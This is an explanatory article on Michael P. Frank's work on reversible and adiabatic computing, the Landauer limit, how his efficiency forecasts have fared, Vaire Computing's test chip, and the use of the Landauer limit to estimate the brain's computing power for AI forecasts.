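# Michael P. Frank on the physical limits of computing, and what they mean for forecasts of AI compute

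## Why does ordinary computing have an energy floor, and how could reversible computing go below it?

Michael P. Frank is a computer engineer who studies how much computing the laws of physics allow for a given amount of energy. Since the 1990s he has worked on reversible computing, in which every step of a computation can run backwards as well as forwards. He argues that ordinary computers are approaching a floor on the energy they use per operation, and that only reversible machines can go far below it. AI forecasters have taken an interest because the energy used per operation limits how much computing can be run. In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published a long interview with him, *Mike Frank on reversible computing*.

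Frank was drawn to AI as a student, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?*, but turned to the question of how efficient a computer could be when he realized how much energy AI would use. At MIT in the late 1990s, he and fellow students designed some of the first fully reversible processor chips. He then held posts at the University of Florida and at the joint engineering college of Florida A&M and Florida State, and worked at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center, from August 2015 until July 2024. Vaire Computing, a start-up trying to bring a reversible chip to market, now lists him as its senior scientist.

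### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, connected the heat a computer gives off with the information it discards. The connection rests on the basic physical fact that two different detailed states of a closed system never evolve into the same state. If they could, entropy (roughly, the amount of unknown detail in a system) could vanish, and the second law of thermodynamics would be false.

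Many physical states can represent the same bit value. A wire holds a 1 if its voltage lies anywhere in a certain range, and an enormous number of electron arrangements produce a voltage in that range. Frank (2005), in *The Reversible Computing Question*, gives a simplified example in which four arrangements of the hardware stand for 0 and four others stand for 1. Erasing the bit forces it to 0 whatever it held before. The laws of physics don't allow different arrangements to merge, so the eight starting arrangements must lead to eight that all stand for 0. A bit known to be 0 could be in any of four arrangements before the erasure, and can be in any of eight afterward. Entropy is the logarithm of the number of possible arrangements, so it has risen by log 2, or k ln 2 in physical units, where k is Boltzmann's constant.

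If this entropy stayed inside the machine it would pile up and eventually scramble the bits. The machine has to expel it as heat, and by the definition of temperature, adding entropy ΔS to surroundings at absolute temperature T takes an amount of heat TΔS. The least energy that erasing one bit turns into heat is therefore

E = kT ln 2.

At 300 K, about room temperature, kT is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules and the Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 0.018 electron volts. Cooling the chip does not avoid this limit, because a refrigerator still has to move the heat into room-temperature surroundings.

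The amount of information erased varies by operation. Frank (2017), in *Fundamental Energy Limits and Reversible Computing Revisited*, gives the general rule that when an operation lowers the entropy of the probabilities over the machine's logical states, the difference must leave the device. For example, a gate that replaces two random bits with their logical AND starts with two bits of entropy. The output is 1 only a quarter of the time, so it carries 0.81 bits of entropy, and the remaining 1.19 bits must leave as heat.

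Landauer's limit applies to discarding bits that are correlated with other bits. A random bit that is uncorrelated with anything else is already entropy, so a machine can push it out into its surroundings and take a random bit back in with no net increase in entropy, as Frank (2019) explains in *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle*. Frank thinks some claims to have violated the limit arise from overlooking this exception. When a computer calculates a bit from its inputs and then discards it without regard to them, the surroundings scramble the correlation beyond recovery, and total entropy permanently increases. Computers calculate nearly all the bits they handle, so the exception rarely helps ordinary machines.

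Laboratory experiments support the theory. In 2012 Bérut and colleagues trapped a microscopic particle in a pair of energy wells representing 0 and 1, and found that the heat of erasure approached kT ln 2 as they erased more slowly. In the same year Orlov and colleagues moved charge through a resistor without erasing known information and lost much less energy than kT ln 2. A more precise version of the first experiment followed in 2014, and a single-atom version in 2018. Frank calls such results unsurprising because he regards the principle as a theorem. The experiments tested very simple systems, so they confirm the minimum heat of erasure but don't show that anyone can build a whole computer that avoids releasing it.

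Some critics have called Landauer's principle false, and others have called it trivial. Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, responded to both complaints in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011). He grants that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law of thermodynamics, but holds that it still explains a good deal. The charge of triviality doesn't weaken the case for an energy floor, because a limit that restates the second law is as secure as the law itself.

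### The reliability limit

The Landauer limit leaves out noise, and in practice noise matters more. Heat makes voltages jitter, and if the energy that separates a 0 from a 1 is not much larger than kT, the jitter will flip bits at random. The chance of a thermal fluctuation of energy E falls off roughly as e^(−E/kT). Setting this equal to the error probability a designer will tolerate, 1/R, gives the usual estimate of the signal energy a bit needs:

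E = kT ln R.

If one operation in 10¹⁷ fails, R is 10¹⁷ and ln R is about 39. The signal energy is then about 40 kT, or 1 electron volt, which is some 56 times the Landauer limit.

At that error rate, a billion devices, each switching a billion times a second, would still make about ten errors every second. Greater reliability takes little extra energy, because the energy grows only with the logarithm of R. In *Introduction to Reversible Computing*, Frank prefers a signal energy of 100 kT, which lowers the error probability to about 10⁻⁴⁴.

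How firm is the rule? In the interview with MIRI, Frank maintained that any reliable, irreversible device at room temperature must dissipate on the order of 1 electron volt per operation, "full stop, end of story." Three years later he was more careful. The rule is informal conventional wisdom, Frank told an audience at Los Alamos, and nobody has stated it formally and proved it in any general way. He even had a possible exception in mind, a scheme he calls chaotic logic, in which each signal fluctuates wildly and only its long-run average carries the answer. He had simulated small circuits of this kind, which is some distance from a working technology. Still, the two limits do not deserve equal confidence: kT ln 2 per erased bit follows from the second law, while 40 kT per signal is a good engineering estimate. (The circuits in real chips use far more than either, for reasons that enter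 into Frank's forecasts.)

### Signal energy need not become heat

Frank's argument depends on distinguishing the energy that represents a bit from the energy that turns into heat. The reliability limit applies to the energy that represents a bit. It becomes a floor on heat only because ordinary chips turn that energy into heat every time they switch.

A wire in a chip acts as a small capacitor. To write a 1, an ordinary circuit connects the wire to a supply at a fixed voltage V. Current flows through the transistor's resistance until the wire holds ½CV² of energy, where C is the wire's capacitance. In the process, an equal amount of energy becomes heat. To write a 0, the circuit drains the wire to ground, and the stored ½CV² becomes heat too. Each switch therefore turns ½CV² into heat, however long it takes.

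Adiabatic switching replaces the fixed supply with one whose voltage rises gradually, so that the wire keeps pace with it and little voltage ever builds up across the resistance. The formula takes one line to derive. Moving a charge CV in time t requires a current CV/t, and a current I flowing through a resistance R for a time t produces heat I²Rt. (R now stands for resistance.) The heat is therefore

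E ≈ CV² × RC/t,

which holds for ramps much longer than RC, the wire's natural charging time. On the way down the supply takes the charge back. Frank (2021), in *Reversible Computing*, sets this method beside conventional charging, and the ratio of the two costs is t/2RC: the slower the ramp, the larger the saving.

This example uses round numbers: a capacitance of 1 femtofarad, 1 volt and a resistance of 10,000 ohms, so RC is 10 picoseconds. Ordinary switching dissipates 500 attojoules (an attojoule is 10⁻¹⁸ joules). The table shows the effect of slowing each kind of circuit, with power given relative to that of one adiabatic chip that switches in 1 nanosecond.

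| Circuit and switching time | Heat per switch | Power of one chip | Chips for the same work | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 ns | 500 aJ | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Ordinary, 2 ns | 500 aJ | 25 | 2 | 50 |
| Adiabatic, 1 ns | 10 aJ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adiabatic, 2 ns | 5 aJ | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Adiabatic, 10 ns | 1 aJ | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 |

Halving the speed of an adiabatic chip halves its energy per operation and quarters its power, so two half-speed chips do the original work for half the power. With ordinary chips at a fixed voltage, two half-speed chips use as much power as one full-speed chip. When power is limited, many slow adiabatic chips can therefore outperform a few fast ones, which Frank sums up in the slogan "Running Faster by Running Slower!" The method suits work that splits into many parallel parts, which is why Quanta Magazine names AI as the most promising application.

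Switching more slowly to save energy means using more chips to do the same work. In the example above, a ramp would have to last about 3.5 microseconds for the heat to fall to the Landauer limit, so it would take some 3,500 chips to match the output of one chip that switches in a nanosecond. This saves money only if the chips cost little compared with the energy they save. Designers also can't slow the circuit indefinitely, because transistors leak current all the time and a longer cycle leaks more. In simulations of an adiabatic circuit that Frank presented in 2005, which included leakage, each transistor lost less than 1 electron volt per cycle out of a signal energy of roughly 100,000, a recovery rate of 99.999%. That figure leaves out losses in the power supply. The supply has to be a resonator, something like a very good pendulum, that sends energy to the circuit and takes it back on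 every cycle, and any energy lost in the resonator reduces the saving.

### Computing without erasing

To drain a wire gently, a circuit needs both a slow ramp and another signal that still records what the wire holds, so that it can start the ramp from the right voltage. If the circuit has discarded that record, it can only discharge the wire abruptly. The logic itself therefore has to preserve information, which connects the circuit design to Landauer's principle.

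Frank (2018), in *Back to the Future*, shows how an OR gate can compute without overwriting information. The output wire starts at 0. Once the two inputs settle, they open a path from a driving line to the output if either is 1. The driving line then rises slowly, and the output rises with it only if the path is open. This overwrites nothing, because the output was certain to be 0 beforehand. After later circuits have used the result, the driving line sinks back and returns the output to 0, recovering most of the charge.

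A long computation produces many intermediate results. Landauer saw that a machine could store them instead of erasing them, but he thought this only postponed the problem, since the memory would fill up. Bennett found a solution in 1973. The machine runs the computation forwards, keeping everything that an ordinary machine would discard, and copies the answer into blank memory. Then it runs the computation backwards until only the input and the answer remain. No step merges two states, so no step has to dissipate kT ln 2 of energy, and the method works for any computation. Frank told MIRI that, at worst, the machine has to clear the space for its final output once.

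Bennett's proof is about logic, and a machine built to follow it needs extra time and memory. Running forwards and then backwards takes about twice as long. The backward run also gives off some heat, so a machine that doubles its steps saves energy only if it cuts the heat per step by more than half. The extra memory can be a bigger problem. A program that would ordinarily discard one bit in each of a billion steps needs 125 megabytes to keep those bits. In 1989 Bennett found versions that need much less memory because they clear intermediate results along the way and recompute some of them later. Lange and colleagues showed in 1997 that a reversible machine can use about as little memory as an ordinary one, but it then runs far more slowly.

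Frank thinks some overhead is probably unavoidable in general, and he and a co-author have proved this for one restricted setting. His analyses suggest that the net advantage of reversible machines grows only as roughly the square root or cube root of improvements in the underlying devices, so making the devices a hundred times better might improve the computer tenfold or less.

### Can a complex machine coast?

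No known law sets a minimum on the heat released by a reversible operation, but that doesn't mean anyone can build a useful machine that exploits this. In his interview with MIRI, Frank compared the state of a computer to a ball rolling along a channel cut through a solid block, with each twist in the channel a step of the computation. He said the fundamental question of the field was whether engineers can make the ball coast through many twists without losing much of its initial energy, and that the field had not yet answered it definitively.

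A tiny crystal spinning in a vacuum can go through billions of turns while losing far less than kT on each, which gives some reason to hope that a reversible computer could also lose very little energy per step. But the crystal repeats one simple motion, while a computer has an enormous number of interacting parts that must follow a long, complicated path together. Each interaction can leak energy as vibration or radiation. Timing is also difficult. In the classic picture of reversible computing as billiard balls colliding on a frictionless table, a small error in when two balls meet grows exponentially with each collision. Frank has proposed circuits in which pulses arrive one at a time, so that the error grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

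Frank is much more dismissive of claims that reversible computing is impossible in principle. In one of these, the mathematician and computer pioneer John von Neumann is said to have proved that every binary decision must dissipate at least kT ln 2 of energy. Frank told MIRI that all that survives is a brief remark in a lecture, with no analysis behind it. A decision creates no entropy when the input already determines the outcome, as it does in most computations. If the outcome is random, the machine only needs to bring in entropy that already existed outside it.

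Another argument appeals to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, whose theorems set a minimum power for sending a message through noise. Frank says he searched every page of Shannon's collected works and found references only to the power transmitted, not to power dissipated. The theorems don't rule out the possibility that the receiver could recover the signal's energy.

A more practical objection is that efficient devices will have to use tiny signals, which noise will corrupt. In *Why I Believe that Reversible Computing Should be a High Priority*, Frank (2005) answers that a reversible machine doesn't need tiny signals. It can keep signal energies at 100 kT and save energy by recovering more of it each time it uses a signal.

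These replies seem to me-free of obvious gaps, but they are replies to arguments for impossibility.

Frank has acknowledged that refuting a proof that reversible computing cannot work is far from making it work. In 2005 he called for a prototype that performs a non-trivial computation while dissipating well under kT ln 2 per operation, including the losses in its clock. He added that if every attempt failed for some unknown reason, that would itself be an important discovery about physics. By 2018 he could point to superconducting circuits, built by Vasili Semenov and colleagues, that dissipate less than the Landauer limit per device, but this result did not cover the complete machine he had asked for. In 2021 he still described the fundamental limits of reversible computing as "a severely under-studied topic."

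## How much improvement has Frank predicted, and how have his predictions fared?

Frank has predicted when ordinary chips will stop becoming more efficient and how much better reversible chips could be. His figures range from 2× to more than 10,000×, largely because some describe a single transistor, some a logic gate with its wiring, and some the cost of running a whole computer.

| Year | Estimate | What it measures |
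|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Reversible computers about 1,000× more cost-efficient than ordinary ones by mid-century | Whole system |
| 2004 | Ordinary transistors about 10× from a practical limit; any irreversible device at most 100× to 10,000× better than the chips of the day | One transistor |
| 2014 | Irreversible rivals to CMOS at most 10× to 100× beyond the limits of CMOS | Energy per bit-operation |
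| 2022 | Ordinary chips about 2× better by 2037; adiabatic chips up to 100× better than ordinary ones | Logic gates; switching per unit of chip area at a given power |
| 2023 | Ordinary chips about 10× from their limit; adiabatic chips 100× to 400× better | Logic gates; switching per unit of chip area at a given power |
| 2025 | Ordinary chips about 2× better over the next dozen years | Logic gates |

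The 2003 estimate is the broadest. At a conference that May, Frank projected the thousandfold advantage for general-purpose, desktop-scale computing, after allowing for the extra steps and memory that Bennett's method requires. In October, University of Florida News' *UF Researcher* (2003) reported that reversible machines could become thousands of times faster and more cost-effective "in the next few decades." It is too early to judge this forecast because mid-century is more than twenty years off.

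In a seminar in September 2004, Frank described a scenario for 2020 in which a reversible 100-watt chip would have 40 layers of circuitry, run at 180 GHz and do up to 20,000 times as many raw operations as an ordinary 100-watt chip. He assumed that, every three years, the energy used in reversible switching would continue to fall 16-fold and the number of affordable layers would double. He offered this only as "one potential" scenario, but nothing like it existed in 2020.

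### Did ordinary chips reach their limits on schedule?

The 2004 seminar also contains Frank's most testable dates, and his argument for them starts with leakage. At room temperature, each factor of ten between a transistor's on current and its off current requires a voltage swing of at least 60 millivolts. A swing of 0.6 volts therefore allows a ratio of at most ten billion, and 0.3 volts at most a hundred thousand. Designers want low voltages because switching energy falls with the square of the voltage, but below some point the added leakage from switched-off transistors wastes more energy than the lower voltage saves. Frank put that point at about 5 attojoules per switch and argued that a limit of this kind applies to any field-effect transistor, whatever its material.

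He then estimated when the industry's trend would reach this limit and the two described earlier. The last column of the next table compares his dates with a later figure from *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023), a talk he wrote with Alexander Edwards of the University of Texas at Dallas. According to the talk, the smallest gates of 2022 used about 5 attojoules.

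| Limit | Energy | Distance in 2004 | Implied date | Position in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 5 aJ | 10× | 2008–2012 | Roughly reached |
| Reliability (100 kT) | 0.4 aJ | 100× | 2012–2019 | About 12× away |
| Landauer | 0.003 aJ | 10,000× | 2019–2034 | About 1,700× away |

Improvement has been slower than Frank predicted. Chips took up to 18 years to make an improvement that he thought would take four to eight. If device efficiency kept improving at its 1997 to 2022 average of 8.3× per decade, it would reach the Landauer limit in another 35 years. Frank was extending a trend line, though, and he expected leakage to stop ordinary transistors from improving long before they reached that limit.

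The 5-attojoule limit also turned out not to be fixed. In 2023 Frank and Edwards still saw room for about an 8× improvement before thermal noise became a problem. Frank had allowed for this in 2004, when he wrote that the leakage limit was probably avoidable and listed ways to lower it. One was to wrap the gate around several sides of the channel, as the newest transistors do.

These comparisons are loose, because both energy figures are round numbers for the smallest gates, and a computer contains much more than those gates. Frank and Edwards compared two supercomputers that had each led the world ranking, ASCI Red in 1997 and Frontier in 2022. Frontier does about 42,000 times as much arithmetic per joule. They attribute a factor of about 200 to better devices and another factor of about 200 to better architecture. So about half of the improvement, in orders of magnitude, came from architecture,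 which Frank's transistor limits don't describe.

Frank's own attempt in 2004 shows how hard it is to convert the reliability limit into computing speed. He calculated that a 100-watt processor working at that limit, with the architectures of the day, could do at most 40 trillion FLOP/s. The Frontier supercomputer does about 5 trillion per 100 watts, an eighth of that. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, has a peak rate of more than 500 trillion per 100 watts. It can exceed Frank's figure without breaking any law of physics because its rate is for 8-bit numbers, which take far less logic than the double-precision arithmetic Frank had in mind. He assumed about 100,000 logic operations per FLOP, plus a hundredfold overhead.

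Frank concluded in 2004 that computer performance would stall within one to three decades without reversible computing. Performance growth has slowed since then but has not stalled. According to Frank and Edwards, the average machine among the world's top 500 supercomputers improved about 460× per decade before 2013 and about 28× per decade afterward.

### How much is left in ordinary chips?

By 2014 Frank had stopped giving dates and instead emphasized the minimum energy needed, about 1 electron volt per operation. He told MIRI that, because of this minimum, technologies that ignored reversibility would get "at best, just 1 or 2" orders of magnitude beyond the limits of CMOS. No other technology has replaced CMOS since then, so this prediction remains untested.

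Real gates use over a thousand times more than 1 electron volt. The limit set by thermal noise applies to a single conducting channel inside a transistor. Frank and Edwards note that a modern transistor has one to four channels, that even the simplest gate has two transistors, and that wiring and connections to other gates multiply the energy by another 30 to 40. On the industry's roadmap, typical signal energy levels off at about 1,250 electron volts around 2030. Chips can therefore be a thousandfold above the textbook limit and still have only about 10× improvement left, because these overheads remain when the channels reach the noise limit.

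The 2× estimate comes from the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, a public document in which the chip industry sets out its expectations. In *Continued Efficiency Scaling of General Digital Compute via Reversible Computing* (2022), Frank used it to argue that ordinary gates would become only about twice as efficient by 2037. In *Industry perspective* (2025), Frank and Edwards made the same argument about the next dozen years.

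IBM provided an early check on the roadmap in June 2026, when it announced the first chip technology below 1 nanometer. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reported up to 70% greater energy efficiency than IBM's 2-nanometer chip of 2021, with products possible within five years. That is a gain of up to 1.7×, about what the roadmap implies. But Greene (2026), in *'This is the next jump in technology'*, reported 70% less energy use, a 3.3× gain that would put IBM years ahead of the roadmap. The lower figure is probably more reliable, because Lee took it from a technical report.

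The combined speed of the top 500 supercomputers rose about six-million-fold between 1993 and 2022. In his 2022 talk, Frank asked whether total computing power could grow comparably over the next 30 years without similar gains in energy efficiency, and answered "ABSOLUTELY NO." This is the closest his estimates come to a forecast about AI. They concern the energy and cost of computing in general, and none of them gives a date for any AI capability. The AI forecasts that draw on his work are inferences made by other people.

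### Where does the figure of 4,000× come from?

Frank's case for reversible chips now rests largely on the model he and Edwards presented in 2023. For each year of the roadmap, they limited the power of each die (a single piece of silicon), then chose the voltage, speed and density of gates that gave the most switching. In the model, an ordinary gate at standard voltage dissipates 240 attojoules per switch at the end of the roadmap, half the 2022 figure. Lowering the voltage to about a quarter of a volt reduces this to 40 attojoules. Adiabatic switching at that same lower voltage reduces it to 0.1 attojoules, about 405 times less than ordinary switching.

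Multiplying the three steps (2 × 6 × 405) gives nearly 5,000. In the model, adiabatic switching contributes a factor of about 400, and the other factor of 12 comes from better transistors and lower voltages, which ordinary chips could use too. Vaire co-founder Hannah Earley hopes for a similar improvement of 4,000× over 10 to 15 years (Boing Boing, 2025, quoting IEEE Spectrum). Frank, posting on Hacker News as mikepfrank (2025), traced that number to the 2023 analysis and acknowledged that it includes some benefits from scaling.

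Leakage sets the ceiling on the adiabatic part. Let R_on and R_off be a transistor's resistance when switched on and off. A slow ramp of duration t loses roughly

E ≈ CV² × R_on C/t + V² t/R_off.

The first term shrinks as the ramp gets longer, and the leakage term grows. Their total is smallest when the two are equal, at 2CV² × √(R_on/R_off). An ordinary switch turns ½CV² into heat, so the best possible saving is a factor of ¼ × √(R_off/R_on). If a transistor conducts ten million times better when on than when off, the maximum saving is about 800×. Frank, posting as mikepfrank in the Hacker News thread, also puts the maximum saving on the order of the square root of the on/off ratio.

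A gain of 400× also requires a lot of silicon. In Frank and Edwards's model, each die runs on only a hundredth of a watt to reach that gain. Suppose ordinary gates at the same low voltage needed 700 watts for some job. Adiabatic gates could do it with 1.7 watts, but only by spreading the work over about 170 dies. The model leaves out current leaking through the gate insulation and the extra circuitry and steps of reversible design. Frank's older rule is that the net advantage grows only as the square root or cube root of the device's improvement. If that rule holds here, a 400× gain at the gate would become roughly 7× to 20× for the computer.

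### Ice River

The measured gains on Vaire's hardware are far smaller. The company's first test chip, Ice River, uses a 22-nanometer CMOS process and combines a resonator with shift registers and adders, which are among the simplest logic circuits. Clarke reported in *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy* that Vaire's simulations, run before the chip arrived, predicted it would recycle 50% of the energy. Earley told Clarke that the engineers had concentrated on the resonator and left the logic unoptimized. Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune in May that early component tests also pointed to a halving of electricity use, though nobody outside the company had verified them.

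Vaire tested the working chip that August. In *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'*, TechRadar reported a saving of around 30% and doubted that this would persuade the operators of large data centers to invest. A 30% saving means about 1.4 times as much work per joule, compared with 2 times in the simulations. A heading in Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives the energy recovery as "177 Fold," which is almost certainly a misprint for 1.77. A factor of 1.77 would still mean a saving of 44%, more than TechRadar's figure, so it may refer to a different part of the chip.

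The test is still an advance, because the resonator and the logic worked together on a chip made by an ordinary commercial process. But it provides little evidence about whether a reversible chip can beat a good conventional one, since the 22-nanometer process is several generations old and adders are much simpler than an AI processor.

Vaire planned a second chip with better logic and speeds approaching 1 GHz. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's silicon as proof of concept, and the news on Vaire's website through September 2026 includes no newer chip. On the same website, Vaire states its "deep belief that all computation will be reversible in 15 years."

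Frank now has a commercial stake in being right. After leaving Sandia, he said it was "the right time to try to commercialize this" in an interview reposted in Fanatical Futurist's *Reversible computing breakthroughs could reduce AI energy consumption x4,000 fold* (2025). His pessimism about ordinary chips doesn't seem to come from the new job, since he gave the same 2× estimate at Sandia in 2022 and 2023 and took it from a public roadmap. The 400× and 4,000× estimates deserve more caution because they depend on a model that he and Edwards called preliminary, and no reversible CMOS chip has come near them.

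### Why have earlier chips not led to products?

Engineers have been building adiabatic CMOS since the early 1990s. In *Prospects for Computing Beyond CMOS*, Theis, a research director at IBM, reported that careful studies in the mid-1990s had found it had no advantage over conventional low-power circuits. He still thought reversible circuits were the only way to achieve dramatic gains in clock speed, but that they needed a new device better suited to the job than the transistor.

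Frank argues that most published "adiabatic" circuits are not fully adiabatic. In 2004 he set out the rules they break. Current must never pass through a diode, a transistor must never switch on while there is a voltage across it, and it must never switch off while current is flowing through it. A circuit that obeys all these rules cannot erase information, so it must be reversible. Frank's own design from 2000, called 2LAL, follows them, and mikepfrank cites studies in which it did about ten times better than other designs.

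A critic in the Hacker News thread argued that full reversibility saves only an extra 20%. Frank took this as a rise in savings from 79% to 99%, and correctly replied that such a rise would cut the remaining loss 21-fold. The critic then explained that he had meant 20% of the remaining loss, which would raise savings only to about 83%. He was describing a different circuit family, so the exchange settled little about 2LAL.

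Adiabatic computing is also criticized for its speed. An expert named Shrivastava says in Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* that it "is a slow process," and that packing in more chips to compensate raises the cost. Frank and Edwards respond that ordinary chips are heading for a slowdown too. If designers used all the gates that the roadmap makes available by 2037 and kept the heat per unit of area constant, clock speeds would have to fall about sevenfold, from 3.2 GHz to 440 MHz. This is a good answer for chips limited by heat, but it doesn't help a buyer whose main expense is the silicon.

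The most serious problem is the resonator. Frank warned in 2004 that the saving can never exceed the resonator's quality factor, Q, which measures how well it holds its energy. The losses of the logic and the supply add up:

1/Q_total = 1/Q_logic + 1/Q_supply.

If the logic alone allowed a 4,000× energy saving, driving it with a resonator with a Q of 3,000 would reduce the overall saving to about 1,700×. Frank's group at Sandia designed a resonator that reached a Q of about 3,000 in simulation with a simple load, but had not yet developed a prototype. Vaire is relying on a tiny mechanical resonator that it expects to recover 99.97% of the energy. The remaining loss would by itself limit the saving to about 3,300×.

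In *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026), Erik DeBenedictis, a former colleague of Frank's at Sandia, blames this component for the field's poor commercial record. He counts about a dozen programs that have made adiabatic CMOS test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none became a commercial product. He calls this an "infinite loop," in which researchers on each new project persuade their funders that the known problems are acceptable risks and then reach the same milestone as the last project.

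His calculation suggests why. For a 100-watt chip running at 1 GHz, with ordinary copper inductors built directly above the logic, he finds that the inductors alone limit the saving to about 6× or 13×, depending on their shape. Other losses would reduce it further. DeBenedictis cites a common rule of thumb that a new technology needs roughly a tenfold advantage to displace an established one, so these designs have almost no margin. The limit applies to copper inductors on the chip and doesn't rule out a mechanical resonator like the one Vaire plans. DeBenedictis told Science News that Vaire is "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it.

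DeBenedictis proposes superconducting inductors, which store far more energy in the same area but have to be kept very cold. One or two layers would be enough for the chips that control quantum computers, which already operate near absolute zero. He estimates that converting a high-end AI chip such as Nvidia's B200 would take hundreds of layers.

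## How has the Landauer limit been used to estimate the computing power of the human brain?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and the Landauer limit gives the maximum number of bits that can be erased per second with a given amount of power. Some AI forecasters have used this relationship to set an upper bound on the computing power needed to match the brain. The most detailed version of this estimate is in Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of advanced AI.

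Earlier forecasters, notably Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, predicted the arrival of human-level AI partly from the date when affordable computers would match the brain. The usual objection is that such computers would also need the right software, which might be very hard to write. Machine learning changes how the brain estimate can be used, because training uses computing power to produce the software, and it requires running the system many times. One image classifier that Carlsmith mentions needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train. An estimate of the FLOP/s needed to run a system like the brain is therefore a starting point for estimating the computing power needed to train one. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra was working on such a forecast.

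Carlsmith looked for an amount of computing power that would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, but not necessarily the smallest such amount. He consulted more than 30 experts, including Frank, and compared four methods. One of them, the "limit method," starts from the Landauer limit.

### From 20 watts to 10²¹ operations per second

At body temperature, 310 K, erasing a bit releases at least 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain's budget is therefore at most

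20 W ÷ (3.0 × 10⁻²¹ J) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second.

An ordinary arithmetic operation turns two numbers into one, so it erases at least one number's worth of bits. If the numbers are 8 bits long, an ideal computer running on the brain's power could do about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Real multiplier circuits also erase their intermediate results. The most efficient conventional design that Carlsmith cites erases 8n² bits to multiply two n-bit numbers, or 512 bits when n is 8, which lowers the maximum to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

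Uncertainty about the brain's energy use hardly affects these figures. Most estimates lie between 10 and 20 watts, and perhaps 25% to 40% of that goes on cell maintenance and other housekeeping. Cold weather doesn't raise the figures either, because the brain sheds its heat into the blood and skull. Carlsmith was puzzled that the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg had arrived at 1.6 × 10²² erasures per second from the same 20 watts. Sandberg probably used the base-10 logarithm of 2 in the formula instead of the natural logarithm, which would give his figure of 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erasure.

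### From erasures to FLOP/s

The calculation so far describes an ordinary computer running on 20 watts, so it applies to the brain only if the brain computes in a similar way. Carlsmith compares the problem to estimating how many bricks are needed to replace an old bridge, given that each brick needs a pound of mortar and the original builders used 100,000 pounds. If the old bridge was made of bricks, 100,000 are enough, but if it was mostly steel, the amount of mortar is no guide to how many bricks the replacement needs. Similarly, a brain that erased few bits could still do work that would take an ordinary computer an enormous number of FLOPs. Bennett's method shows that any computation can in principle be done with few erasures.

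To convert bit erasures to FLOP/s, Carlsmith must also assume that the brain's smallest useful operation erases at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce that operation. He considers arguments from the nature of algorithms and from the brain's hardware.

According to the algorithmic arguments, useful computing generally discards a lot of information. Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, gives an example in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020*. When a rock flies at someone's head, trillions of photons travel from the rock to the eye, and the brain has to reduce them to a decision to dodge left or right. Riedel thinks it very unlikely that reproducing the brain's work takes more than one FLOP per erasure. Jared Kaplan, then a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, agreed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared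 Kaplan, January 23, 2020*. He expected computing systems to erase roughly one bit per operation, because they don't usually perform a long series of complicated operations on a bit before discarding it. The rock example is good evidence that the brain erases many bits, but it doesn't show how much the brain computes before erasing them.

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, did not think the energy cost of erasure could limit the FLOP/s required. He argued in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* that brains might have relied on reversible components from the start if evolution had found them. As an example, he imagined a protein that multiplies by a large matrix. The multiplication would have to be invertible to avoid erasing anything, but Christiano thought suitable invertible multiplications were as useful for deep learning as any others.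 Kaplan did not find this a helpful example of what a brain might do.

David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute doubts that reversible computing avoids the energy loss from erasing information. He said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* that anyone who wants to reuse a reversible computer must first erase the old input and everything the machine stored along the way. Bennett's backward run clears the intermediate results without erasing them, so this objection is strongest for inputs and outputs. Riedel told Open Philanthropy that inputs and outputs are much smaller than the intermediate results for most interesting computations. Carlsmith left the dispute open, but if Wolpert is right, the brain can do less of its computing without erasing information.

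The hardware arguments are more convincing. To do a FLOP's worth of work for less than the Landauer limit, the brain would need components that waste almost no energy, but its known components waste a great deal. According to Carlsmith, a typical spike, the electrical pulse a neuron sends, dissipates 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ kT. One molecule of ATP, the fuel that cells use, releases about 25 kT, or 36 times the Landauer limit. Kaplan pointed out that the brain is warm, has large components, boosts its signals to overcome noise and relies on diffusion, none of which suits reversible computing.

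Wolpert told Open Philanthropy that the computation cells do when they assemble proteins uses only about a hundred times as much energy as the Landauer limit. He expects neurons to be much less efficient, but said he doesn't know.

Christiano's upper bound doesn't depend on erasure. He was very willing to bet that the brain needs at least 10 molecules of ATP to do as much computing as one FLOP. By Carlsmith's estimate, the brain can use at most about 2 × 10²⁰ molecules per second, so 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s should be enough to match it. This is 350 times lower than the figure that assumes one FLOP per erasure, and it rests on a judgment about cells instead of a law of physics. Carlsmith concluded that the most persuasive arguments hardly rely on the Landauer limit. If those arguments replace the limit, there is no special reason to divide the brain's energy by kT ln 2 instead of some larger number.

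### What did Frank say about the brain?

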